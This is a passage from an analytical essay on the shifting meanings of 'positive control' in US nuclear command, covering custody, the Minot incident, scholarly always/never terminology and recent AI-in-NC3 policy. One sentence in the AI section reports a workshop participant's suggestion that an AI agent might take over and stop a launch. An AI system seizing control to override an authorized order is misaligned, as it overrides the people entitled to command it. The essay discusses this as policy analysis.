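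These texts only imply a link between the two-person rule and "positive control". The Air Force set out the rule in 2013 and again in 2020 without using the phrase. Air Force doctrine calls the two-person concept a "positive measure", and the *Handbook* puts it under procedural security. The definition of unauthorized access comes closest to making the link, since it mentions "positive control" and a two-person team is an obvious way to supply it. That inference is reasonable, but these rules don't state that "positive control" means the two-person rule.

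### Codes that accept and reject

Unlike "positive control", "positive control material" has a definition. The Department of Defense's manual on personnel reliability defines it as sealed authentication systems, permissive action links, coded switch systems, positive enable systems, and certified computer data for nuclear missions or launch control. A sealed authenticator is a card that a launch crew takes from its safe and compares with an incoming message. A positive enable system keeps a silo missile from launching until it receives a specific code.

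The same card serves both halves of the always/never rule. If its codes match those in the message, the crew has evidence that the order is genuine and can act on it, but if they don't match, the crew must treat the order as false.

Losing the card and having it copied therefore cause different problems. A crew without its card cannot confirm a genuine order, which damages assured use. If an enemy has secretly copied the card, the crew can still carry out the President's order, but it might also accept an order from the enemy. Good custody of the card guards against both loss and copying.

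"Positive" has another sense in "positive enable", where the missile stays locked until a code arrives. Similarly, the crews of 1958 turned back unless they heard "go". In both cases there is no attack without a message, but this resemblance doesn't show that one name came from the other.

The department's manual divides jobs in the reliability program into two classes. It puts people who control or account for authenticators and codes in the "critical" class, along with people who can directly or indirectly cause the launch or use of a weapon. Armed guards are in the less sensitive "controlled" class.

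The two-person rule also applies to some of these devices when no weapon is nearby. If an operational code that cannot be overwritten passes through a device, the Department of the Air Force requires its units to keep the device under the two-person concept or store it by an approved method. One method is a reinforced vault with motion detectors and two locks that no single person can open. In practice, this applies the two-person rule to positive control material, although the Air Force does not use that term in this passage.

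### Six missiles at Minot

A mistake in 2007 shows how the meanings differ. On 29 August, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all of them should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight, flew to Louisiana the next day, and stood there for hours before anyone noticed the error. For about 36 hours, nobody responsible for the weapons knew that they had left storage.

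The Air Force investigated, and a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the case in 2008. They found that airmen had skipped or botched required checks at several points between the storage area and the aircraft.

Custody was the sense of positive control that failed most completely. Nobody signed for the six warheads as nuclear weapons, and nobody at either base could have said where they were. Staff at Barksdale could not take proper charge of the warheads because they did not know the weapons had arrived.

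The mistake did not affect the United States' ability to carry out a President's order, so it did not reduce positive control in the assured-use meaning. It did not damage any warning system, command center or radio link, and the missiles were on their way to retirement.

Prevention failed only in part. According to the Department of Defense's *Handbook*, a bomber crew needs a code from outside to pre-arm its weapons. Nobody had sent one, and the warheads' own protections against accidental detonation were still in place. But the parked bomber lacked the guards that nuclear weapons require, so a thief or saboteur would have faced far fewer obstacles than usual.

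The two-person rule helped little, even though many people handled the missiles. The rule depends on people who can detect a wrong procedure, and those who moved and loaded these missiles believed the warheads were dummies. The flight crew did not know that six of the missiles were nuclear either, so they could not have taken this into account if an engine fire had forced them to choose between dropping the missiles and trying to land with them.

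## What does "positive control" mean when it is paired with "negative control"?

In the US surety rules, "positive control" mostly means prevention. Scholars of nuclear command call prevention "negative control" and use "positive control" to mean making sure that the forces carry out an authorized order. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, described negative control as "Do not shoot until told" and positive control as "But respond reliably to authentic orders".

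A force can usually follow both instructions in peacetime. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, explains why they conflict in a crisis. In normal times, the main aim is to prevent unauthorized use. But if a military kept its peacetime restraints in a severe crisis, an enemy could defeat it by destroying its central command. Steinbruner estimated that either superpower could do this to the other with between 1 and 5 percent of its own arsenal. Armed forces therefore plan to shift the balance toward positive control as they go on alert.

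Steinbruner doubted that leaders could fully direct that shift, because the procedures are too complex and widely dispersed. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, American officials ordered an alert purely as a diplomatic signal and expected to keep it from the public. He thought this showed how little they knew about what they were ordering, since US forces cannot go on alert without the public finding out.

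### Who came up with the pair?

Peter Feaver, whose work is a standard reference on the always/never dilemma, was not the first to define positive and negative control. At least two other writers had defined both terms before his book *Guarding the Guardians* came out in 1992, seven years after Carter's article.

In his Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *On Limited War, Escalation Control, and Command, Control and Communications*, Air Force captain Waltensperger (1986) defines positive control as assurance that the forces will carry out any authorized release order precisely. He defines negative control as "strict assurance" that nobody will use the weapons otherwise. He thought a country needs positive control in war and negative control mainly in peace. Just before these definitions, he quotes a 1985 book by Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a leading analyst of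 nuclear command. The quoted passage describes both preventing unauthorized launches and ensuring authorized ones, but doesn't use either term.

The other was Steinbruner, who wrote that "outside observers" had come up with the label "negative control" and that it was not standard usage in the military. Carter gave no source for the pair. Analysts were probably already using both terms by the mid-1980s, but it is unclear who used the pair first.

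"Positive control" was the older of the two terms, as the Air Force had used it for its bomber procedure since 1958. If the analysts borrowed it from there, they changed its meaning considerably. Under the Air Force procedure, a bomber turned back unless it received a "go" order, which fits Carter's "Do not shoot until told", his description of negative control. Waltensperger's thesis contains both usages. Shortly after defining positive control, he mentions the "Positive Control Launch" of bombers, so the Air Force's name was still in use in 1986.

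Feaver's framework uses terms other than positive and negative control. His article *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (winter 1992–93) proposed a general way to reason about how new nuclear states would control their weapons, because reliable data on their systems were scarce. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), he and Giles David Arceneaux define the always/never dilemma and two types of command, "assertive" and "delegative", citing *Guarding the Guardians* for all three. Their definitions do not mention positive or negative control.

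Later writers joined the two vocabularies. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) credits Feaver with the always/never problem but cites *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987), edited by Carter, Steinbruner and Charles Zraket, for the positive/negative and assertive/delegative distinctions.

### Which measures belong on which side?

In *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter about India and Pakistan, Mian gives the fullest list. Positive control includes early warning, procedures for assessing an attack, command centers, communications, and the armed units themselves. Negative control includes coded locks, guards, the two-person rule, and warhead designs that make an accidental detonation less likely. Including those designs makes negative control broader than in Carter's version, because "Do not shoot until told" is an instruction to people and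 doesn't address accidents such as a fire in an aircraft carrying a warhead.

Some measures, such as removing unreliable personnel, support both positive and negative control. An unreliable person might fail to act on a real order or act without one. Between 1975 and 1990, the United States disqualified 3 to 5 percent of its cleared nuclear personnel each year, for reasons such as drug or alcohol problems, serious crime, negligence and erratic behavior.

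Other measures, such as permissive action links, strengthen negative control but weaken positive control. Waltensperger asked at what point such safeguards would make leaders doubt that a launch order would work. Early Indian plans, as Mian describes them, could raise the same doubt, because an order to use nuclear weapons would go out as separate coded messages over independent communication systems, and a unit would need all of them before it could act.

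Suppose a unit is sent two messages, each with an independent 90 percent chance of arriving. If the unit needs both, a genuine order gets through 81 percent of the time. If either is enough, it gets through 99 percent of the time, but an enemy has to forge only one message instead of two. Extra channels can therefore strengthen either positive or negative control, depending on whether the unit needs both messages or only one.

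US Strategic Command tries to measure part of positive control. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that Hayes's institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon within the time limit. Hayes treats this as a matter of positive control, which he describes as ensuring "that nuclear weapons always can be used".

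The measurement starts when the message is sent and ends when the weapon is released, including the time crews spend decoding and authenticating the order and operating permissive action links. A lock used for negative control can therefore lower the measured performance of positive control. Strategic Command also grades the radio links between its airborne launch control aircraft and the missile silos. It rates 99 percent connectivity over a year as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable.

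Planners leave the crews' result out of a weapon's probability of arrival, which was about 0.65 in the earlier invented example. If crews had a 95 percent chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, including that chance would lower the figure to about 0.62. The real numbers are classified, and Hayes concludes that the overall probability of achieving positive control is unknown.

He also warns that the tests may overstate how well the system would work under attack. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, though he couldn't really explain how the system did this. That record is good evidence about positive control in peacetime, but Carter and Steinbruner worried mainly about what would happen after the first warheads had landed.

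### Who is able to fire?

Positive and negative control are aims, whereas assertive and delegative command are ways of distributing the ability to fire. Under assertive command, political leaders centralize decisions and physical control of the weapons, often by storing warheads separately or locking them with codes. Under delegative command, lower-level commanders have usable weapons.

Being able to fire a weapon is different from having permission to fire it. Mian writes that a unit holding a weapon should be one that "cannot (as opposed to may not)" use it without approval. Under delegative command, a unit is able to use its weapon even when it does not have permission.

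Arceneaux and Feaver classify Britain's command, for example, as delegative because the navy has complete physical control of the missiles on its submarines and no technical lock prevents a crew from launching them. Each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe on board, that tells the commander what to do if contact with the political leadership is lost. Even so, no sailor can launch a missile alone. Waltensperger cites a report that launching one from an American submarine took at least 15 people in different posts.

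According to Arceneaux and Feaver, assertive command favors the "never" half of the dilemma and delegative command favors the "always" half. Narang comes close to equating assertive command with negative control and delegative command with positive control. He classifies states that favor negative control as assertive and most that favor positive control as delegative.

Leaders can also get positive control by building better links to their forces. Mian reports that the United States spent almost $200 billion on the command and communications system for its strategic forces. Pre-delegation is much cheaper but riskier. According to Narang, China has kept most of its force under tight central control and practiced preparing and releasing its missiles as if it had already suffered a nuclear attack. China has both assertive command and positive control if those links survive, but its force fails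 impotent if they don't.

Leaders do not fire the missiles themselves, so every state eventually has to delegate the ability to fire. Narang therefore asks when a state does so.

| When units gain the ability to fire | Narang's examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | United States during the Cold War; British submarines | Complacency, and small risks that add up over the years |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan and North Korea, probably | Units take over unfamiliar weapons under great stress |
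| In the middle of a war | Israel in the 1970s; South Africa in the 1980s | The state cannot ready a weapon in time, or outside help comes too late |
| Late in a war, with the launch order | China | The attack cuts off the units before they can receive the order |

Israel and South Africa fit the table less well than the other states. They planned to reveal or test a weapon so that the United States would step in, and they might never have given the regular military the ability to use one. Much of the table is also inference, since states keep these arrangements secret.

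Arceneaux and Feaver also classify command by timing, but into three types. One is "conditional" command, in which states delegate early in a crisis. They point out that an enemy may read the preparations as an attack, and that military commanders gain influence just when political leaders most need to keep events under control.

### Can a leader "cede" positive control?

Narang also uses "positive control" in a way that does not fit Carter's definition. He writes that negative controls delay the people who hold the weapons until someone removes those controls, with "positive control ceded to the users at that point". And he describes a force that favors positive control as one that would fail deadly.

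Part of this follows from Feaver's framework, in which delegation helps meet the "always" half. But Arceneaux and Feaver say that half requires weapons to "always launch when ordered", which is different from requiring that a unit be able to fire without an order.

In Carter's sense, positive control gives the person who issues an order confidence that the forces will carry it out. Narang gives the phrase another meaning when he writes that leaders cede positive control, because a leader cannot transfer that confidence to a crew. The crew receives the ability to fire, which fits Narang's definition of delegation as ceding the ability to use nuclear weapons "irrespective of the authority to do so".

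Elsewhere in the same paper, Narang writes that some states would delegate early in a crisis "to retain positive control", although the first passage describes delegation as giving it away. The two passages are compatible if "positive control" means the crew's ability in the first and the state's continued ability to use its force in the second. Neither meaning is quite the assurance that a leader's own decision will be carried out.

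Pakistan shows why the difference matters. India has the stronger conventional army, and Pakistan relies on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to deter an invasion. One weapon for this is the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 kilometers. Narang thinks that in peacetime Pakistan can store the Nasr's warheads apart from the missiles under tight central control. If the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan would probably mount the warheads on the missiles and prepare to move the batteries up behind the front. There might then be few if any physical controls to stop a battery from firing, though it would still officially need an order from the National Command Authority, which heads Pakistan's nuclear command.

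India might try to jam or destroy the communication links to the batteries. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier whom Narang cites, has suggested that Pakistan must design at least this part of its force to fail deadly if communications break down. Narang describes the result as ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened the country's existence.

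While the link still works, delegation strengthens positive control in Carter's sense. If the National Command Authority orders one of these batteries to fire, the order is more likely to succeed than it would have been with the warhead in storage, because the battery is already assembled, in position and unlocked.

Now suppose the link is down. If the leaders want the battery to fire, their order will not arrive, and the brigadier will decide whether to fire. If they want it to hold fire because they are close to a ceasefire, the brigadier may fire anyway. The battery can fire in both cases, so positive control in Narang's "ceded" sense is intact, but the leaders have no assurance in either case that the brigadier will do what they want.

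If the leaders had told the brigadiers in advance to fire under certain conditions once contact was lost, a launch that met those conditions would be authorized use. The leaders could have some confidence that it would happen, but they still couldn't call it off. A brigadier who fired without advance authority would be committing the act that negative control is supposed to prevent.

The instructions Pakistan's commanders would have are not publicly known. Khan writes that Pakistan has advertised its command organization for years without any public debate about how well it would work in the transition from peacetime to crisis or war. Narang presents his own account as a hypothesis. It is a plausible reading of Pakistan's incentives, but no full-scale Indian invasion has tested it.

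Positive control is therefore less closely tied to failing deadly than Narang's definition suggests. A force can have strong positive control and still be fail-safe, as long as its communication links are good enough. Narang writes that a state that delegates as late as China needs a system that can maintain both positive and negative control throughout a conflict.

### Use-oriented and restraint-oriented control

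Mian also calls positive control "use-oriented" and negative control "restraint-oriented". Use-oriented control means that the forces use the weapons when the proper authority orders it, and restraint-oriented control means that they cannot use them without such an order.

Mian cites *Accidental Nuclear War*, a December 1990 *Scientific American* article by Blair and the physicist Henry Kendall. His note is attached to a sentence that contains both sets of names, so it is unclear whether Blair and Kendall used both or whether one set is Mian's paraphrase. Either way, Mian traces the idea to the American analysts who were writing about nuclear command in the 1980s, even though his own subject is South Asia.

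The plainer names are harder to misread. A reader who knows the Department of Defense's surety formula could easily take "positive control" in a scholarly article to mean strict prevention, but probably wouldn't read "use-oriented control" that way. The new name also makes Narang's sentence easier to question, because it would be odd to write that a leader had ceded use-oriented control to a brigadier, and more natural to write that the brigadier could now fire.

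Both sets of names presuppose that everyone knows whose orders count. After its 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan announced that the prime minister would have the final authority to use nuclear weapons and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee would be the strategic commander of the nuclear force. General Pervez Musharraf, the first chairman to hold that role, overthrew the prime minister in October 1999.

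## Do the meanings conflict, or only differ?

The table compares the four meanings of "positive control", along with Narang's use of the phrase for something leaders cede to the people who hold the weapons.

| Meaning | What is assured | Who is in control | Failure it guards against | If no message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured use | The forces carry out a valid order | The President, through links to the forces | A valid order goes unexecuted | The assurance is gone, and the crew's instructions and codes decide what happens |
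| Prevention | Nobody uses a weapon without a valid order, and none goes off by accident | The President, with locks and second officers holding everyone else back | Unauthorized or accidental use | The weapon stays unused |
| Custody | A known person or unit has charge of the weapon | The custodian | Theft, loss or tampering | The custodian keeps the weapon |
| Launch and return | Bombers get off the ground but attack only on a "go" order | Strategic Air Command for the take-off, the President for the attack | Destruction on the runway, or an attack after a false alarm | The bomber turns back |
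| Narang's "ceded" control | The unit can fire even if its leaders are dead or out of reach | The unit that holds the weapon | An enemy disarms the force by cutting its links | The unit can still fire |

### When the link is dead

The last column shows the sharpest contrast. If an enemy jams every radio, a 1958 bomber crew that hears nothing by its turning point goes home, while a Pakistani missile battery of the kind Narang describes can fire. Each force is "under positive control" by at least one definition. Neither is in the assured-use sense, unless its leaders gave it instructions in advance, because no order can reach it.

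The contrast is partly between instructions and ability. Narang counts American bombers on airborne alert as highly delegated, yet the same B-52 could be under positive control in both senses, because its crew had instructions to turn back and the means to go on. The two senses conflict only when someone has to decide what to build. A coded lock on that bomber would have enforced the instructions to turn back, but it would also have removed the crew's ability to attack without hearing from anyone.

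That choice depends on how long a state expects its communications to last. Narang mentions rumors that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network to command its nuclear forces. An enemy would probably jam that network as soon as a crisis began, so he thinks it would not be irrational for Kim Jong Un to give units the ability to fire while readying them.

### Two probabilities

Two probabilities make the comparison between assured use and prevention more exact:

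A = the chance that the forces carry out an order, if the President has given a valid one

U = the chance that a weapon is used or goes off, if there is no valid order

In the assured-use meaning, positive control gets stronger as A rises, and in the prevention meaning, it gets stronger as U falls. A and U do not have to add up to one, because they describe different situations.

The Department of Energy's "denial of authorized use" is one way for A to fall, and it includes acts that only make people think a component is broken. Its term "deliberate unauthorized use" covers theft as well as unauthorized detonation. Both terms are limited to deliberate acts, while A and U also reflect accidents and breakdowns. For example, a radio that breaks down by itself lowers A, and a bomb that explodes in an accidental fire counts toward U.

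In its 1958 memorandum, the U.S. Air Force gave different weight to preventing an unauthorized attack and to making sure an attack order got through. The chief of staff wrote that "the entire force" would turn back without authority to attack, but that "a large portion" would receive the "go" word if the order came.

Improving one of the two probabilities can worsen the other, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one officer carries out a valid order with probability 0.98 and acts without one with probability 0.001. A designer with two such officers can require both to act or let either act alone.

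If both officers must act and their errors are independent, A is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 and U is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. If either may act alone, a valid order fails only when both fail, so A is 1 − 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9996, but U is 1 − 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.002.

| Design | A, independent errors | U, independent errors | A, linked errors | U, linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
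| Both must act | 0.9604 | 0.000001 | 0.962 | 0.0001 |
| Either may act | 0.9996 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.0019 |

"Either may act" ranks first and "both must act" ranks last under the assured-use meaning, and the order is reversed under the prevention meaning. A designer told to "strengthen positive control" without being told which meaning applies could produce either design.

Which design is better depends on how often each situation comes up and how bad each failure would be. Suppose the 0.001 is a yearly figure and there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the President gives a valid order. Over a million years, requiring both officers would cause about 39 more valid orders to fail and prevent about 2,000 unauthorized uses. Requiring both is then better unless a failed order is more than about 50 times as bad as an unauthorized use. This calculation treats the chance of war as fixed,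 but a low A could invite an attack.

### When officers make the same mistake

In the last two columns of the table, the officers' errors are no longer independent. When one officer errs, the other makes the same error one time in ten. They might both believe the same forged message, or one might talk the other into the error.

Requiring both officers to act now gives much less protection, because U rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, while A hardly changes. Letting either officer act alone becomes less reliable, because a valid order now fails about five times as often. The two meanings still rank the designs in opposite order, but the gap between the designs is smaller. If the officers always made the same errors, both designs would perform the same as a single officer.

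Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, raised a similar problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and Sagan argued that this could make the facilities less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers (a "common-mode error", because one cause disables the whole system). Guards might also slack off because others are on duty, or the people running the facility might take more risks because they feel safer. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of these three ideas, including common-mode error.

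The size of such effects is unclear. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not independent components but pointed out that no public data show how strongly they affect one another. In one of Sagan's examples, each guard is 75 percent effective alone and every added guard lowers that figure by 15 percentage points for all of them, so a force of six achieves nothing. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every added guard, it no longer fell to zero. The "one time in ten" in the table is uncertain for the same reason. It could be far too high for two officers who check each other carefully, and too low for two who are friends.

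The Department of Energy requires two independent measures, and it accounts for such dependence by counting measures as one if they can stop a chain of events only in combination. The department also prefers the first measure to act as early in the chain as practical and the second as late as possible.

### How to improve both

The conflict between A and U comes from having only two officers. With five officers of the same quality, any three of whom must act, a valid order would fail about once in 13,000 cases, and an unauthorized use would happen about once in 100 million. Both probabilities are lower than in either two-officer design, provided the errors are independent.

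This is an example of a more general result. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued that enough fallible people in the right arrangement can make perfect decisions, as long as their individual decisions are better than random. The obstacle is cost. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (1991), Sah compares the result to Moore and Shannon's theorem about building reliable systems from unreliable parts, and notes that complete reliability would take infinitely many parts.

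Shared errors set a limit sooner than that. If an enemy had a one-in-10,000 chance of forging an order that convinces every officer, the five-officer team would launch without a valid order about once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 100 million. Adding officers would hardly help, but better authentication would.

Some changes to authentication improve both probabilities, but not all do. Suppose a code consists of letters and digits, and each character has a 0.1 percent chance of arriving garbled. A four-character code arrives intact 99.6 percent of the time, and a forger would guess it about once in 1.7 million tries. With 12 characters, the chance of a lucky guess drops below one in a billion billion, but the code arrives intact only 98.8 percent of the time. If headquarters sends the longer code twice and the crew needs only one intact copy, the crew gets one 99.99 percent of the time.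 Compared with the four-character code, this makes forgery harder and a genuine order more likely to get through, but the transmission is longer.

Authentication helps an officer tell whether an order is real, so it avoids much of the trade-off of the permissive action link. But it does not stop an officer who knows there is no order and wants to fire anyway. Stopping that officer requires a code that unlocks the missile or warhead, and this brings back the trade-off. War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, calls this an enabling code.

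Some devices do restrict the weapon with little effect on A. Feaver (2017) describes sensors that block a nuclear detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and changes in altitude that an intended use would produce. The sensors prevent a detonation if the weapon is dropped or bumped on the ground, but they don't require anyone to send anything during a real attack. The main drawback is that a faulty sensor could stop a weapon from working when it should.

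Good custody usually helps with both probabilities too. If a warhead is stolen, the President can't use it and the thief might be able to. More guards can help here, despite Sagan's warning. In Bunn's example, five guards facing three attackers are in serious trouble if one of the five has changed sides, but a single traitor among 20 should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks. Bunn reports that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-person rule.

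Custody can hinder assured use when a weapon has to change hands quickly. A warhead in a central vault is easier to guard than one on a missile in a forest, but takes longer to fire. The Department of Defense says safety, security and control are interrelated, and requires officials to consider how a decision about one affects the others.

### Which pairs conflict?

Assured use and prevention conflict when a designer has to achieve both with the same people, messages and equipment. They are logically compatible, though, and a force can do well on both if it is funded to do so.

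Narang's "ceded" control conflicts with prevention more directly. A unit that can fire without hearing from anyone has the ability that a coded lock is meant to remove. Better radios would give leaders less reason to want such a unit, but they would not resolve the conflict.

Launch-and-return overlaps with both, since taking off early serves assured use and turning back serves prevention.

Prevention and custody also overlap, because one way to prevent misuse is to keep strangers away from the weapons. They differ when the custodian is the one who might misuse them. A submarine captain with proper charge of the missiles meets every requirement of custody but might still be able to fire them without an order.

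The remaining differences are mostly about what is being controlled. Custody applies to a particular weapon, launch-and-return is a procedure for bombers, and assured use applies to a whole force. If one warhead out of 1,000 goes missing, custody of that warhead has failed, but the force can carry out an order almost as well as before. An enemy who destroyed every command center could leave the President with no way to give an order, even though each warhead was still with its proper custodian.

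## How is the phrase used in writing about AI and nuclear forces?

Of four substantial texts about AI in nuclear forces from 2025 and early 2026, only one uses the phrase "positive control". The other three use "human control", "human judgment", "human in the loop" and "always/never", which are also ambiguous. Four texts are too few to show how common the phrase is, and nothing in them suggests that confusion over it is widespread.

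### The text that uses it

Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, defines positive control in *On the Precipice* (2026) as "ensuring nuclear weapons can always be used exactly as ordered". He defines negative control as ensuring that nobody can use them without explicit authorization from the President. (He is not the Hayes who examined Strategic Command's measurements.) Hays uses the two terms as scholars do, with positive control meaning assured use, and treats them together as another name for the always/never rule.

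Readers of Hays therefore know what the phrase means, but the footnote cites the Department of Defense's *Handbook* and DoD Instruction 3150.02, where "positive control" means something closer to what Hays calls negative control. The mismatch is mild, because Hays may have meant the footnote to support only the always/never rule, which the *Handbook* does contain, and not the two names.

Hays also writes that positive and negative control together define nuclear surety. His definition is broader than the instruction's, whose four standards are all about prevention. If a radio failed and a genuine order never reached a submarine, that would be a failure of surety as Hays defines it, but it wouldn't violate any of the four standards.

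His standard for positive control, "exactly as ordered", is stricter than Carter's "respond reliably", since a missile that flew an hour late or hit the wrong target would count as a failure. His definition of negative control is loose because it covers only "use". Read literally, it would exclude accidents such as a bomb exploding in a burning aircraft, since nobody used the bomb.

Hays uses different terms when he turns to AI. He wants new technology to preserve "meaningful human control", and he argues that stability depends less on speed than on "assured control and deliberate restraint". Assured control and deliberate restraint look a lot like positive and negative control, which he has already defined, but he does not make the connection there.

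### Texts that manage without it

The Federation of American Scientists never uses "positive control" in its account of the 2025 workshop. It writes of an "Always/Never" mission instead. It says NC3 ensures that nuclear weapons will be used only at the direction of the President or a legal successor, and that they will never be used without proper authorization. These are the same requirement in different words, and neither version requires that the weapons work when the President orders their use.

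The "always" half comes in only with the next sentence, about keeping the President in reliable communication with the forces. Assured use can evidently slip out of an account that avoids the ambiguous phrase altogether. (The federation also writes, of predictive models, that they could reduce the risk of "accidental or authorized use". It presumably meant "unauthorized".)

The federation also uses the terms "effective control" and "meaningful human control". It admits that nobody has fully settled what "effective control" means or at what point AI would erode it, and it wants experts to define "meaningful human control" for Congress. Most of the workshop's concerns were about machines having too much influence over a launch, but one participant suggested that an AI agent might take over and stop one. If the President had ordered that launch, this would be a failure of assured use.

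Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also doesn't use the phrase "positive control" but describes what scholars mean by positive and negative control. Lin writes that the chain of command is supposed to get a properly authorized order to the launchers and to prevent a launch without one.

Lin prefers the term "human control" and uses it in two senses. In the first of his five principles, it means that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons and know enough to judge a machine's output. In the fifth, he proposes that AI could "enhance human control over nuclear weapons". His examples are software that continuously screens the records of people with access to the weapons, and sensors that recognize an authorized person by their walk. These serve prevention and custody. A country could have excellent human control in the second sense and very little in the first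 if its vaults were secure but its leader simply approved every computer recommendation.

Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more careful about terms than most. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of the President's authority, from NC3, the means of exercising it. He asks leaders to affirm "human oversight and control" in every aspect of deploying and using nuclear weapons, but does not define that phrase.

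He worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. A language model that helps an analyst summarize ordinary intelligence could shape what a President believes in a crisis without anyone realizing it. Such influence falls outside both positive and negative control as the scholars define them, as does a strike that a President orders because of a false alarm.

General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also promised to keep a human "in the loop". Later that year, the President nominated Vice Admiral Richard Correll to lead the command, and Correll answered written questions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Neither he nor the committee uses "positive control" in the long section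 on NC3. But he writes there that the command's NC3 center ensures the President has "assured Nuclear Command and Control under all conditions", which is the assured-use meaning of "positive control".

Correll also repeatedly calls for forces that are "safe, secure, effective, and credible". This is another ending for the formula that the Department of Defense elsewhere completes with "under positive control". An effective weapon works, and a credible one convinces an enemy that it will. Neither word is about keeping the weapon away from unauthorized people.

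| Source | Words for control | Meaning they carry | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hays | "Positive control" and "negative control" | Assured use and prevention | Yes, a short one for each |
| Federation of American Scientists | "Always/never", "effective control", "meaningful human control" | Mostly prevention, and decisions by people | Only for "always/never", and it leans toward "never" |
| Lin | "Human control" | Decisions by people in one place, prevention and custody in another | No |
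| Shanahan | "Human oversight and control" | Decisions by people who know what shaped their information | No, though he defines command and control |
| Cotton | A human "in the loop" | People take part from warning to launch | No |
| Correll | "Assured" command and control | Assured use | No |

The phrase has not vanished from writing about nuclear command in general, as Cortino and Murphy's account from 2026 shows.

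### "Positive human actions"

Congress used wording close to "positive control" in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which made it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three things AI might compromise: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists took that wording from the bill. Hays quotes a version that differs by a word or two but means the same thing.

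Here, "positive" describes "actions", not "control". A positive action is something a person does rather than lets happen. Two officers who turn their keys to launch missiles have each taken one. If a computer launched the missiles unless an officer pressed "cancel" within a minute, the officer would be involved, but a launch would need no positive action from anybody.

The principle resembles the bomber procedure of 1958 because no attack happens unless someone acts. This supports the prevention meaning of "positive control", but it does little to ensure that the weapons are used when a genuine order arrives, because anyone who has to act might be dead, confused or unwilling.

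The part about validating communications is different, because authentication serves both meanings.

Congress wrote the provision as a statement of policy and used the words "should not". The clause about positive actions also applies only to execution, which comes after the President has decided. Software that analyzed the warning and recommended a strike would not breach the clause, as long as people still carried out the order.

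*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, interprets the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping the final authorization under human control. That may well be what the section's supporters wanted, but it goes further than the text, where the words about human action concern the steps after authorization.

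Encode calls the section the first US policy on AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the same section in June 2025 but still concluded that the government had no guidance to manage or constrain such uses. Both can be right, because Congress had stated a principle without specifying how officials should test a particular piece of software or how much risk they should accept when approving it.

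The next year's act had a subtitle on artificial intelligence, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to turn the principle about nuclear launch into a rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the committee's draft would largely bar the military from letting AI launch nuclear weapons or use lethal force unless the system incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment".

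If that last condition also applies to nuclear launches, AI could take part in one as long as somebody considered the level of human judgment appropriate. As Lin points out, the Pentagon had already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive on autonomous weapons.

The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) states more plainly that the purpose is to ensure that "a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons". Slotkin had proposed her own bill, and she voted against the defense bill as a whole. "On the switch" is narrower than "in the loop" and closer to "positive human actions", since it puts the person at the point of launch. A person there can prevent a launch that a machine would have made, but may also fail to carry out one that the President has ordered.

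The draft does not cover targeting, an earlier stage of the process. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee did not adopt a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed one on 2 June in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). In June 2026, all of this was still committee language and had not become law.

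### Which loop?

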